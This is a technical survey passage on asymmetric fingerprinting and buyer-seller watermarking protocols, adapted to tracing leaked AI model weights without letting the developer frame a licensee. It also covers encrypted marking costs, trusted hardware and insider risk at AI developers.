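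In every case the experimenters also acted as an honest tracer who kept the codebook secret, so the results don't cover colluders who have stolen the codebook or a developer that itself leaks a recipient's copy.

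## Keeping the developer from framing a licensee: asymmetric fingerprinting and buyer-seller protocols

A dishonest developer can frame a recipient, even if the statistics contain no errors, by leaking a duplicate of that recipient's marked copy. Choi, Sakurai and Park (2003) suggest in *Does It Need Trusted Third Party?* that a seller may do this in the hope of making money by claiming that illegal copies are in circulation.

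The same problem affects an honest developer. If Birch did leak the model, Birch can reply that the developer posted it or that someone broke into the developer's servers. The developer could have produced any evidence it has against this itself. Choi and colleagues conclude that nobody can assign responsibility to either side when both could have made the copy.

The remedy is a procedure that delivers a copy only Birch sees but still lets the developer trace it. Researchers designed such procedures for pictures, music and films, so they call the two parties the seller and the buyer. Here the seller is the developer and the buyer is a recipient such as Birch.

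### A secret that only the buyer knows

*Asymmetric Fingerprinting* (Pfitzmann and Schunter, 1996) has the buyer put a secret into its own copy. The seller can learn the secret only if that copy turns up in public, so the seller's knowledge of it serves as evidence of a leak. The scheme is called asymmetric because only the buyer initially knows the full codeword, whereas in ordinary, symmetric marking both sides know the mark.

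Poh (2009), in *Design and Analysis of Fair Content Tracing Protocols*, sets out the procedure:

1. The seller gives the buyer a serial number. The buyer adds a random string that it keeps to itself, and turns the two into a codeword with a collusion-secure code such as Boneh and Shaw's.
2. The buyer commits to each bit of the codeword. A commitment works like a locked box: the seller cannot look inside, and the buyer cannot change the contents. The buyer signs all the commitments together with a description of the item it is buying.
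3. The buyer opens the boxes that hold the serial number. For the rest, it gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the seller that the boxes hold a valid codeword without revealing which one. Without this step, a buyer could commit to junk that nobody could trace.
4. The seller locks the bits of the original in boxes of the same kind and combines each with one of the buyer's. The combined box holds a 0 if the two bits agree and a 1 if they differ. Only the buyer can open it.

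If the original bits are 1011 and the codeword is 0110, the buyer ends up with 1101. Before a leak, the seller cannot rebuild the buyer's copy from the original, the serial number and the signed boxes it holds. If 1101 turns up in public, the seller compares it with 1011, recovers 0110 and looks up the serial number. It then shows a judge the codeword, the signed boxes and the description. An innocent buyer can clear itself by opening one box whose bit differs from the codeword's, and a buyer who cannot do this loses the case.

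The procedure protects the buyer well but is slow, because it needs a commitment for every bit and many rounds of proof. Poh describes an attempt to shorten the proofs, but the shortened version turned out to let the seller extract the hidden information. Bianchi and Piva (2013), in *Secure Watermarking for Multimedia Content Protection*, add that marks made by flipping bits are too fragile for real media and that the changes are too noticeable.

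Watermarking researchers took up the question soon afterwards. In *Watermarking Schemes and Protocols for Protecting Rightful Ownership and Customers Rights*, Qiao and Nahrstedt (1998) considered the customer's rights alongside the owner's. Later authors call the danger that a seller will frame a buyer the customer's rights problem. Choi and colleagues still class Qiao and Nahrstedt's work as symmetric, because the owner knows each buyer's mark.

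### The Memon-Wong protocol

Memon and Wong's *Buyer-seller watermarking protocol based on amplitude modulation* (1999) describes a protocol built on El Gamal encryption. In 2001 they published the version that most later work builds on. That version avoids the buyer's long proofs by having a third party, the watermark authority, generate the watermarks.

The seller must mark the weights without being able to read the mark, and the buyer must not see the unmarked weights. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible because it lets the seller calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. With additively homomorphic encryption, multiplying the encryptions of two numbers gives an encryption of their sum. The 2001 version uses RSA encryption, where the same multiplication gives an encryption of their product, so the seller scales each number instead of adding to it.

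According to Poh, most later protocols use Paillier's additive scheme instead. Basic RSA always encrypts the same number to the same ciphertext under a given key. If a mark consists only of 0s and 1s, the seller can read it by encrypting a 0 and a 1 with the buyer's public key and comparing the results with the encrypted mark. Paillier's scheme prevents this by mixing a fresh random number into every encryption.

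In Poh's account, the protocol runs as follows:

1. A certificate authority checks the identities of the seller and the buyer and signs their public keys.
2. The watermark authority makes a random mark W, encrypts each number in it with the buyer's public key, and signs the encrypted list. The buyer can decrypt W but cannot swap it for another mark, because it cannot forge the signature.
3. The buyer sends the encrypted list to the seller with its order, and the seller checks the signature.
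4. The seller puts a mark of its own, V, into the item. V is an ordinary mark, different for each buyer, and the seller uses it to find a suspect after a leak.
5. The seller encrypts the result with the buyer's public key, shuffles the encrypted W into a secret order and combines the two lists.
6. The buyer decrypts the combined list and gets an item that carries both marks.

The buyer knows W, so it could subtract the mark if it also knew where each number went. The secret order prevents that.

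After a leak, the seller reads V from the leaked item and uses it to find the buyer's record. The seller then gives the judge the leaked item, the version that carries only V, the secret order and the signed, encrypted W. The judge gets W from the watermark authority, puts it in the secret order and tests whether the leaked item contains the result. V alone would prove nothing, because the seller made it.

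The second test also helps against coalitions. If Alder and Birch merge their copies and the result happens to show Cedar's V, the judge will look for Cedar's W and find no more of it than would appear by chance. The judge still needs a threshold for this comparison, set in the same way as for any other mark.

### An example with three weights

Suppose Birch licenses a model with three weights, which the developer has scaled to whole numbers. The developer's mark V changes them by +2, 0 and −1. The authority's mark W for Birch is 1, 3, 2. The developer's secret order puts the second number first, the third next and the first last.

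| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| With V added | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| W in the secret order | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Birch's copy | 15 | 22 | 9 |

The developer knows the top two rows and Birch knows the bottom one. Neither knows the third row, because only the developer knows the order and only Birch knows the numbers.

The developer still computes the last row, but in encrypted form. In a toy example, the Paillier key is built on 35, which is 5 × 7. To encrypt a number m, the sender picks a random number r, multiplies (1 + 35m) by r³⁵ and keeps the remainder after dividing by 35², or 1,225. With r = 2, the mark 3 becomes 683. With r = 3, the weight 12 becomes 747. The developer multiplies 683 by 747 to get 510,201, which leaves a remainder of 601 when divided by 1,225.

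Birch can decrypt this because it knows that 35 is 5 times 7. It raises 601 to the 12th power, divides by 1,225 (the square of 35) and keeps the remainder, 176. It then subtracts 1, divides by 35 to get 5, and multiplies by 3 to get 15, the sum of the mark and the weight. Anyone can factor 35, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

If a model with the weights 15, 22 and 9 appears online, the judge subtracts 12, 20 and 8 and sees that the result, 3, 2 and 1, is Birch's W in the secret order. To fabricate this evidence without a leaked copy, the developer would have to guess the numbers, which is easy for three but infeasible for several hundred.

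### Moving a mark to another model

Once a copy leaks, the seller can recover the shuffled mark by doing the same subtraction as the judge, then add the mark to anything else it owns. Lei, Yu and colleagues (2004) pointed out this weakness, known as the unbinding problem, in *An efficient and anonymous buyer-seller watermarking protocol*. Suppose a thief posts Birch's copy of a small, outdated model. The developer takes the mark from it, adds it to its newest model and accuses Birch of leaking that one too. The authority's signature covers only the encrypted mark, so the judge cannot tell which model the mark belongs to.

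Pfitzmann and Schunter had avoided this by having the buyer sign a description of the item along with its commitments. Lei and colleagues revived the idea. For each purchase, the buyer creates a new key pair and signs an agreement that describes the item. The authority makes a new mark for that purchase and signs the encrypted mark, the new public key and the signed agreement together. If the mark were moved to another model, the agreement signed with it would describe the wrong model. The drawback is that the authority has to be available at every sale, whereas Memon and Wong's authority deals with the buyer beforehand. *A new buyer-seller watermarking protocol without double embedding* claims to be more efficient and uses one mark instead of two.

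For model weights, the agreement would have to identify the model precisely. A judge can easily tell two films apart but may struggle to distinguish two releases of a model that differ only by some further training.

Poh reports that Deng and Preneel (2008) found a fault in the last step of the repaired protocol, where the judge encrypts W again and compares the result with the encrypted mark on file. Under Paillier's scheme, the result depends on a random number, so the comparison would almost always fail and a real leaker would escape. In the toy example, the mark 3 becomes 683 with one random number and 642 with another. Poh concludes that the protocol has to use encryption without random numbers, such as basic RSA, which makes simple marks readable again. The authority might avoid this trade-off by storing the random numbers it used, so that the judge could repeat the encryption exactly.

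### An authority that works with the seller

The watermark authority knows W. If it passes W to the seller, the seller can rebuild the buyer's copy at any time, even before a leak. Choi and colleagues say that the Memon-Wong protocol prevents framing only if the authority is "memoryless and not malicious". But in Poh's account the authority must keep W to give to the judge. Choi and colleagues list the buyer as a participant in the dispute. If the buyer supplied W, the authority could forget it, but the judge would then depend on the accused party for evidence.

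Choi and colleagues tried to hide the choice of mark from the authority. Their method is based on a way to deal cards for poker played by post. The authority makes several marks and encrypts each one, and the buyer picks one and adds a second layer of encryption. The authority then removes its own layer without knowing which mark is underneath, and the buyer removes the other. This needs a commutative cipher, whose layers can be removed in any order.

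Goi, Phan and colleagues broke the method in two ways in *Cryptanalysis of Two Anonymous Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocols* (2004). The cipher that Choi and colleagues chose produces several numbers for each message, and one of them stays the same when the buyer adds its layer. The authority can compare that number with its own list and see which mark the buyer picked. A better cipher would prevent this attack but not the second, in which the seller shows the authority the encrypted mark that the buyer sent with its order. The authority made every mark on the list, so it recognises the one the buyer chose.

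Goi and colleagues therefore propose that buyers make their own marks, so that there is no authority to bribe. This moves the risk to the seller, because a buyer could choose a mark that is easy to remove. Poh found flaws of this kind in two such protocols and concludes that it is hard to do without the authority unless the buyer also proves that its mark is sound, as in Pfitzmann and Schunter's slow procedure. He offers a faster "semi-fair" protocol, but it relies on the seller being more trustworthy than the buyer, so it would do little for a licensee that fears being framed by the developer.

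### Disputes and anonymous buyers

Under Pfitzmann and Schunter's procedure, an accused buyer has to open its commitments or lose the dispute. This is harsh on a licensee that has lost its keys or no longer exists by the time the developer investigates. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi (2000), in *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-Repudiation*, object that the accused has to take part in any trial just to deny the charge. They want the seller's evidence to be enough on its own to convince a judge. This would also help an innocent licensee, since nobody could treat its silence or lost records as proof of guilt.

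The judge also has to be honest. By the end of a dispute under the Memon-Wong protocol, the judge has W, the secret order and the version with V, which are enough to rebuild Birch's copy. *Watermarking protocol of secure verification* warns that a dishonest arbitrator could remove the mark from a copy and resell it. With model weights, one of the judge's staff could post a second copy, and its mark would again point to Birch.

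Many of these protocols also let buyers stay anonymous, which Memon and Wong's does not. In the version by Lei and colleagues, the certificate authority certifies a key without a name on it and reveals the buyer's identity only after the judge has found that buyer's mark in a leaked copy. Goi and colleagues showed that the two protocols they examined keep buyers anonymous only if the watermark authority is honest. Anonymity matters little for model weights if the developer knows its licensees from their contracts. It also adds a risk of wrongful attribution, since an error in the certificate authority's list of names would direct the accusation at the wrong company.

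### A proof instead of repairs

In each of these cases, researchers published a protocol and argued that it was secure, and others found an attack that the argument had missed. Rial, Deng and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *A Provably Secure Anonymous Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocol* that existing buyer-seller protocols had no formal security analysis. They defined security by comparison with an ideal world, in which a perfectly honest party collects everyone's inputs and hands out the results. A protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that would be impossible in the ideal world. They proved that an anonymous buyer-seller protocol meets this definition, then implemented it and measured its efficiency.

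A proof like this rules out attacks on the exchange of messages, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It does not cover events outside the exchange, such as a theft from Birch's servers.

### How a seller can rewrite Tardos biases

Tardos codes create a problem that the earlier protocols do not solve. The chance of a 1 at each position must equal the secret bias the seller chose for that position. If buyers made their own codewords, they would need to know the biases, which would help colluders avoid being traced. But if the seller draws the codewords, it knows them all and can forge any buyer's copy.

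In *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes*, Charpentier, Fontaine, Furon and Cox describe another way a seller can frame a buyer, without making or leaking anything. The seller waits until somebody else's copy leaks, then changes its record of the biases until an innocent buyer's score passes the threshold.

Suppose the leaked model and Birch's codeword both have a 1 at a position with bias 0.9. The match adds 0.33 points to Birch's score. If the developer claims that the bias was 0.1, the same match adds 3 points. The developer can even pick positions at random and draw their false biases from the usual distribution. A match then adds about 2.16 points on average, and a mismatch subtracts the same amount.

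An innocent buyer's codeword usually matches the leaked one at more than half of the positions, and at three quarters of them if the colluders copied the bit of a randomly chosen member at each position. Scoring with the true biases cancels this out. If the developer redraws the biases, an innocent buyer gains about 1.08 points for every position changed in the three-quarters case. For a code of 1,000 positions with ten buyers and a roster-wide false-accusation rate of 0.001, the simple threshold is about 136 points, so changing about 126 positions would be enough on average to bring an innocent buyer to the threshold. With three colluders, who would each average about 212 points, the innocent buyer matches their score after the developer has changed about a fifth of the code.

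A judge who examines the false biases will find nothing odd, since they follow the right distribution. If the judge also asks for the codebook, to check whether the share of 1s at each position fits the bias, the developer can redraw the other buyers' bits to match. Only a copy from an uninvolved buyer would then expose the fraud. The seal that Karim and colleagues lodge before any leak would also prevent it, provided the seal covers the biases. Even then, the developer would know Birch's whole codeword and could leak Birch's copy.

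### Letting the buyer draw its codeword blind

The buyer needs to receive a random bit that the seller doesn't learn. Oblivious transfer does this by letting the recipient get one of several items the sender offers. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the recipient learns nothing about the others. In a protocol by Josep Domingo-Ferrer that *Lime* (2014) describes, the seller splits a document into parts and prepares two versions of each, and the buyer receives one version of every part by oblivious transfer. A dishonest seller can offer the same version twice, so that it knows what the buyer received and can reproduce it. *Lime* finds this weakness in every asymmetric scheme based on oblivious transfer that had appeared by then.

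Charpentier and colleagues also have the buyer pick blind, but from lists that the seller has to publish beforehand. For each position of the codeword, the steps are:

1. The seller rounds the secret bias to a whole number of hundredths. For a bias of 0.9, it makes a list of 100 encrypted entries, 90 of which contain a 1 and 10 a 0. It stores the list in a public directory that nobody can alter afterwards. All buyers use the same lists.
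2. For each buyer, the seller shuffles the 100 keys that open the entries and encrypts every key with a secret of its own.
3. The buyer picks one encrypted key, adds its own layer of encryption and sends it back.
4. The seller removes its layer and returns the key, still under the buyer's layer. The buyer removes that layer, opens one entry and reads its bit.

The buyer gets a 1 with probability 0.9, as the code requires, and the seller doesn't know which bit the buyer got. The cipher has to be commutative, as in the card-dealing method. Raising a number to a secret power is commutative because (m^a)^b equals (m^b)^a. The seller must not be able to recognise the chosen key when it comes back, so the fault that Goi and colleagues found in another commutative cipher would break this scheme too.

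The public lists prevent both frauds described above. The seller can't change a bias after a leak, because the judge opens the list and counts the 1s. It also can't fill its lists with identical entries to learn everyone's bits, because the judge would see that the biases don't follow the Tardos distribution.

However, a seller who knows nothing about the codewords cannot trace a leak, since it has no bits to score. The buyer must therefore reveal about half of its codeword in a second blind exchange with the roles reversed. The seller chooses which positions to see and uses the same ones for every buyer. Buyers do not learn which positions these are, so colluders do not know which bits the seller will use to trace them.

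To put the codeword into the item, the seller prepares two versions of each block, one for a 0 and one for a 1. Suppose a weight is 15 in the 0 version and 18 in the 1 version. The buyer sends its bit b encrypted with Paillier's scheme. The seller cubes the encrypted bit, which multiplies the hidden bit by 3, and then multiplies the result by an encrypted 15, which adds 15. The buyer decrypts 15 + 3b, which is 15 or 18.

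A colluder could cheat by encrypting a different bit from the one it drew, which would give the coalition a difference to exploit where there should be none. The seller therefore asks the buyer to open some of the encrypted bits at positions the seller already knows. In the paper's simulations, 50 checks were enough for typical code lengths and coalitions of fewer than 100.

After a leak, the seller scores the half of each codeword that it knows and sends the judge a list of suspects. The judge checks the scores, gets the keys to the public lists from the seller, and asks each suspect for the keys that reveal the rest of its codeword. The judge accuses only suspects whose scores pass the threshold.

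A dishonest seller could build a model that matches Birch's bits at every position the seller knows. The judge can guard against this by scoring only the hidden half, where the seller does not know Birch's bits. Birch then has the same protection as any innocent recipient in an ordinary Tardos code. A buyer who conspires with the seller can arrange to receive bits of its choice and so escape accusation, but this does not help the pair frame anyone else.

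The hidden half has to be long enough to support an accusation by itself, and the known half long enough to find suspects, so the code becomes about twice as long. For coalitions of ten among 1,000 buyers, the earlier estimate of 6,800 bits would grow to about 13,600. The judge still needs the suspects' cooperation. Charpentier and colleagues say that every asymmetric scheme they know of needs a trusted third party for accusations. In other protocols, buyers' private inputs make it hard to enforce a collusion-secure code, so Bianchi and Piva, reviewing the field two years after the scheme appeared at a conference, call it a promising direction.

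### Who can frame a buyer

The table covers framing by the seller, alone or with an accomplice. In every protocol the buyer also has to trust the judge.

| Protocol | Who can frame the buyer | What else the buyer has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marked copies | The seller, at any time | The seller's honesty and the security of its servers |
| Tardos code with unsealed biases | The seller, even without leaking a copy | The seller's honest record of the biases |
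| Pfitzmann and Schunter | Nobody alone | The certificate authority, and the buyer's own ability to open its commitments in a dispute |
| Memon and Wong | The seller after a leak, by moving the mark to another item; the seller and the watermark authority together at any time | A watermark authority that doesn't share marks |
| Lei and colleagues | The seller and the watermark authority together | A watermark authority that doesn't share marks, and a precise description of the item |
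| Choi and colleagues | The seller and the watermark authority together, as Goi and colleagues showed | A watermark authority that doesn't share marks, although the protocol was meant to make this unnecessary |
| Oblivious transfer with two versions, as in *Lime* | The seller, by offering the same version twice | A seller that offers two different versions |
| Charpentier and colleagues | Nobody alone, if the hidden half of the codeword is long enough | A public directory that nobody can alter, and the buyer's own records of its picks |

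## Fitting buyer-seller protocols to model weights

No preprint on asymmetric fingerprinting, buyer-seller watermarking, non-repudiable delivery or marking under encryption seems to offer a licensee of model weights the same protection against being framed by the developer. A suitable protocol may exist in a cryptography journal or in a company's private practice. Several papers have similar titles or aims but solve a different problem.

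### Related schemes that leave the licensee exposed

*Model Copyright Protection in Buyer-Seller Environment* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a seller who publishes a model for anyone to download but wants only paying customers to use it. The seller encrypts a copyright image with a 256-bit key, turns the result into a faint pattern and trains the model to answer correctly only when an input carries that pattern. On small photographs, accuracy was between 90% and 94% with the pattern and below 13% without it. This controls who can run the model, but everyone downloads the same weights, so a leaked file can't be traced to any recipient. If a key leaked, the scheme couldn't show whether the seller or the buyer had released it, because the seller makes the key and sends it to the buyer.

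Li, Wang and Liew (2021), in *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider a buyer who takes over a model outright and fears that the seller could later use a hidden mark to claim it back. To rule that out, the buyer needs a test that always distinguishes a marked model from a clean one. Li and colleagues point out that this contradicts covertness, the usual requirement that outsiders can do no better than guess whether a model is marked. Such a test would not help a licensee anyway, since a licensee's copy is meant to carry a mark. The paper also describes a protocol for parties who train a model together, in which a coordinator puts a different "surveillance key" into each party's copy to trace traitors. That protocol needs a trusted coordinator, which a licensee who fears being framed does not have.

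*FIT-Print* (2025) deals with developers who falsely claim that someone else's model is a copy of theirs. Developers register their fingerprints with a trusted verifier, who records the time. This register can show when a developer first claimed a mark, but it can't distinguish the copy Birch received from a duplicate of it, because both carry the same mark.

The closest match for delivery is *Attestream* (2026), which covers streams of training data. The provider signs a record of each delivery, the consumer signs a short digest of the file, and both signatures go on a shared ledger. The paper states that "the provider cannot frame a consumer", because a leaked file counts against a consumer only if it matches a fingerprint whose digest the consumer signed. This stops a provider from inventing a fingerprint after a leak. But a provider that keeps the marked file it delivered can leak that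 file itself, and the fingerprint will match the consumer's exactly.

A signed receipt would still be useful for weights. Karim and colleagues say that their scheme would need one, together with an authenticated setup, to prove independently that a station was issued the copy listed under its name. In the case against Birch, the receipt would support the claim that the developer assigned Birch that codeword, but it would not show that the leaked model came from Birch's copy.

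### A credential that innocent and guilty recipients both hold

In ZK-Trace, the scheme of Karim and colleagues, each station also has a credential. The station draws a secret string and publishes equations that the secret satisfies except for a known number of errors. Finding the secret from the equations is computationally hard. In a dispute, the station gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the secret. The proof is tied to a digest of the whole model, so nobody can reuse it for a different model.

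The proof shows that whoever answers an accusation against Cedar is the enrolled station and not an impostor. But Cedar would hold a valid secret whether or not it had leaked its copy, so Karim and colleagues state that knowing the secret does not clear anyone. They say an accused station is cleared by a fault in the accusation, such as a codeword that doesn't match the sealed registry entry or a score whose certificate fails.

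The credential doesn't restrain the server either. The server chooses the tracing codeword, which does not depend on the station's secret. As Karim and colleagues note, sealing the registry does not stop the server from writing the same codeword into a second copy. For the credential to protect Cedar from the server, the mark would have to depend on Cedar's secret, and the server would have to write the mark without being able to read it.

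### Fine-tuning on encrypted weights

Buyer-seller protocols for pictures and films can do this because the seller only has to add one encrypted number to another. Many marks for neural networks come from training instead. Karim and colleagues fine-tune each copy for roughly 300 rounds, training it to keep its accuracy and show the right bits. *EverTracer* (2025), a method for recognising stolen language models, fine-tunes the model on a chosen set of texts and later checks whether a suspect model has memorised them.

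Suppose the developer tried to fine-tune Birch's copy towards a codeword that only Birch could read. The developer would start with unencrypted weights, but each correction would depend on the encrypted codeword, so the changed weights would be encrypted after the first step. Every later step would have to multiply encrypted numbers together and apply the network's non-linear functions to them, which Paillier encryption can't do and fully homomorphic encryption can do only with a great deal of computation.

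*Felid* (2026) reports one of the faster results for language models. It fine-tuned a two-layer network on a batch of 16 examples in 650 seconds, compared with 5,238 seconds for earlier work. At that speed, 300 batches would take about 54 hours, and a large language model has dozens of much bigger layers. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a small network for ten passes over 4,800 images of handwritten digits in about 49 minutes. It reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% for an unencrypted version, so the obstacle is speed and scale. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) calls encrypted training of deep networks "largely underexplored", since gradients and weight updates have to stay encrypted through many passes over the data.

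*Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a protocol in which a server does the heavy computation while a client trains an adapter that the server never sees. This resembles what Birch needs, but the protocol assumes public base weights. Birch's mark would also be a separate adapter, which Birch could leave out.

### Adding a mark prepared in advance

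The developer can avoid encrypted training by training beforehand and adding the result. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes two such methods. One subtracts a clean model's weights from a marked model's and adds the difference to other models of similar design. The other stores the mark in an adapter that the developer merges into the weights. The digit adapters of Liu and colleagues also work this way.

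Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add a small amount of random noise to one layer of a language model and later test whether a text correlates with that noise. The method needs no training, and they report essentially no loss of quality. They designed it to recognise machine-written text, so using it to tell a thousand recipients apart would be new, but it marks the model by adding noise, which is the operation that Paillier encryption supports.

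The remaining problem is the size of the file. For example, a model might have 70 billion weights of 16 bits each. With a 2,048-bit Paillier key, each encrypted number takes up 512 bytes instead of two. The developer can save space by packing several weights into one encrypted number. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* recommends this for items in which one bit of the codeword governs many values. At 32 bits per weight, 63 weights fit into one encrypted number. The processor times below assume 1,000 encryptions a second on one core.

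| What the developer encrypts | Size of the download | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 GB | none |
| Every weight separately | 36 TB | 2.2 years |
| Every weight, 63 to a number | 570 GB | 13 days |
| Only 4,800 marked weights | 140 GB | 5 seconds |

Encrypting each weight separately is impractical for most licensees. Packing makes the download about four times the size of the plain file, which a large customer could manage, and the developer can divide the 13 days among many cores. In *SHE-LoRA* (2025), several parties tune a model together and encrypt part of their updates. Packing and selection cut their average encryption time by at least 98% compared with encrypting every adapter parameter.

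Encrypting only the marked weights adds almost no overhead, but it reveals the mark's location to the licensee. Karim and colleagues tested leakers who knew the location of their marks and their own codewords. The leakers retrained their copies to reverse one mark and scramble another. When they spent as much effort as the developer had spent on marking, 5 of 20 copies escaped detection. With twice that effort all 20 escaped, and with four times all 20 set off the test for tampering. The tracer never flagged an innocent station, so the harm fell on the developer. A developer could hide the marked weights among encrypted decoys. If it packed several numbers into each ciphertext, encrypting 1% of the model would make the download only about 4 GB larger.

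### Two locked versions of every shard

Packed encryption gives the licensee one of two versions of each block of weights, according to its secret bit. The developer can get the same result without arithmetic on encrypted numbers. In this second illustration, it cuts the 140 GB file into 10,000 shards of 14 MB and makes two versions of each, with slightly different weights. It encrypts each of the 20,000 versions with its own key, using ordinary fast encryption, and sends them all. Birch downloads 280 GB, gets one key from each pair by oblivious transfer, and assembles a working model. The developer does not learn which versions Birch opened. It should use new keys for each licensee, or two licensees could open each other's versions by swapping 320 kB of keys.

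If Birch could choose freely within each pair, it could pick its own codeword, which a Tardos code does not allow. Birch could instead use the method of picking blind from a list of 100 hidden entries, with each entry holding the key to one version. Ten thousand lists contain a million entries, or about 256 MB if each takes 256 bytes, which would add little to the download.

The design works only if every mix of versions performs equally well, and there are 2^10,000 possible mixes. If each version is the original shard plus its own random noise, as in the method of Block and colleagues, then any mix is the original model plus one random draw of noise, and the developer can judge the typical copy by testing a few hundred mixes. But Block and colleagues put noise into a single layer, and nobody seems to have tested noise in every shard of a large model. Average accuracy may also hide damage.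 When Karim and colleagues marked a satellite-navigation network, its accuracy on their usual test fell by about 4.5 points, but the share of each interference class that it recognised fell by 10.9 points on average, and by more for the harder classes.

Reading such marks should be easy in principle. A shard holds seven million weights, and the developer checks which of the two versions the leaked shard is closer to. If a leaker's later changes are independent random noise 100 times as large as the mark, the correct version is still closer by almost 19 standard deviations. Real fine-tuning is less random, so a developer would need to measure how many bits survive it.

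Each mark also has to stay inside its own shard. If the adapters for different digits of a codeword change the same weights, as they might in a scheme like that of Liu and colleagues, the developer cannot make two independent versions of each shard. Sending the adapters separately from the base model would give Birch an unmarked copy. Encrypted addition handles overlapping adapters better, because several encrypted changes to the same weight can be added together.

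To trace a leak, the developer needs either some of Birch's choices or an ordinary mark of its own. Birch could reveal half of the choices without knowing which half, as in the Tardos-based protocol, which gives the developer 5,000 bits and leaves 5,000 for a judge. By the simple length estimate for Tardos codes, 5,000 bits are enough to trace coalitions of about eight among 1,000 recipients, at a roster-wide false-accusation rate of 0.001. If the developer instead uses its own mark to find a suspect, as Memon and Wong's seller does, all 10,000 choices can stay hidden until the trial. Either way, Birch loses the protection if the developer ever sees the assembled copy, for example while repairing Birch's servers.

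### Marking by a neutral party

A neutral company could mark the copies and deliver them, so that the developer never holds Birch's copy. The company could use any kind of mark, including fine-tuning, because it would work on unencrypted weights. The developer would have to give the company its unmarked model, and if that leaked, no codebook could show where it came from. Birch would have to trust the company to keep Birch's copy safe and not pass it back to the developer.

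In the sharded design, the neutral company holds only the 20,000 keys, about 640 kB, because the developer sends the locked shards to Birch. For each shard, the company draws a bit with the right bias and sends Birch the matching key. It then tells the developer half of the bits. This replaces oblivious transfer with a random draw, and the company never sees the weights. Like Memon and Wong's watermark authority, the company could still collude with the developer to frame Birch, in this case by revealing the other half of the bits. This design needs the least new cryptography of these arrangements, so a licensor could probably build it now if mixed shards turn out to work.

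Li and colleagues list the weaknesses of relying on a single notary to verify ownership, which also apply here. Only those who recognise the notary accept its decisions, a break-in puts every case it handles in doubt, and an attacker can stop the whole system by overloading it. They propose instead that a community of volunteers check the evidence and vote. This works badly for weights, because each volunteer has to download the entire model to read the mark. Publishing the evidence also lets an eavesdropper destroy that mark in other copies.

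### Marking inside trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look into, and sign a statement of which program ran there. A developer could load its unmarked weights into an enclave, where an agreed program would draw Birch's codeword, mark the copy and encrypt it with Birch's public key. The developer would receive the encrypted file and half of the codeword, while the other half would leave the enclave encrypted for a judge. Because the program works on unencrypted numbers inside the enclave, it could mark the model by fine-tuning, and the download would stay at about 140 GB.

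Birch would check the signed statement before accepting the copy. It would then have to trust the chip maker, which controls the keys behind those signatures, and whoever reviewed the program. The program has to draw its random numbers inside the enclave, or combine them with numbers from Birch. Otherwise the developer could supply the numbers, run the program again and produce an identical copy.

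Physical control is a harder problem because the developer owns the machine and has the time and motive to attack it. Housing the machine at a neutral company would remove the developer's opportunity to do so. The company would see less than if it marked the copies itself, but the developer would again have to send its unmarked weights, encrypted, to another company's site.

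## Guarding the developer's marked copies and codebook

Nobody seems to have tried any of these arrangements on a large model, so for now a developer that marks copies will probably hold everything needed to recreate them. It has the unmarked model, the codebook and the tool that writes a codeword into the weights, and it often keeps the finished copies too. Anyone who obtains a finished copy, or the other three items together, can release a model that incriminates a recipient of their choice. The mark will be the same whether that person is an executive, a disgruntled engineer or an intruder.

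In Karim and colleagues' ZK-Trace, the stations train the shared model on their own data. One server averages their results, draws the secret codewords, writes them into the copies and later scores a leaked model. Karim and colleagues explicitly assume that this server is honest but curious, meaning that it may study whatever it holds but will not break the rules. They need this assumption because a leak of the server's duplicate of a recipient's copy would look the same as a leak by the recipient.

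A well-meaning company can still fail to meet this assumption, because the assumption covers everyone with access to the company's systems. If 50 employees can reach the codebook, the model and the marking tool, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of misusing or losing them, the chance of an incident is about 0.5% a year. (These figures are invented, since nobody has published real ones.) That is five times the one-in-1,000 chance of error that the earlier example allowed for chance matches over the whole life of a codebook. Not every incident would lead to a false accusation, but longer codewords would not reduce this risk.

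### Insiders and intruders at AI developers

For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including senior staff of frontier AI companies and national security officials. They disagreed about several threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing or blackmailing employees, getting an accomplice hired, and finding extra, less secure copies of the data. An archive of customers' marked copies could easily become a source of such copies.

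RAND sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers they should stop. SL2 covers most professional but opportunistic attackers. It leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3, the first level to cover insiders, calls for fewer people with access to the weights, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person for sensitive steps, and a programme for spotting insider threats. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have since begun to turn SL5, which should withstand the most capable states, into a standard for AI data centres.

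It is unclear which security level developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most frontier developers are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, though none says so publicly. The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3. If the speaker's guess is right, many developers are only now putting in place the controls RAND recommends to guard against their own staff.

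A recent American prosecution suggests how long an insider can keep taking files. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors alleged that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the material to his own computer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors at trial put the total at more than 500 files.

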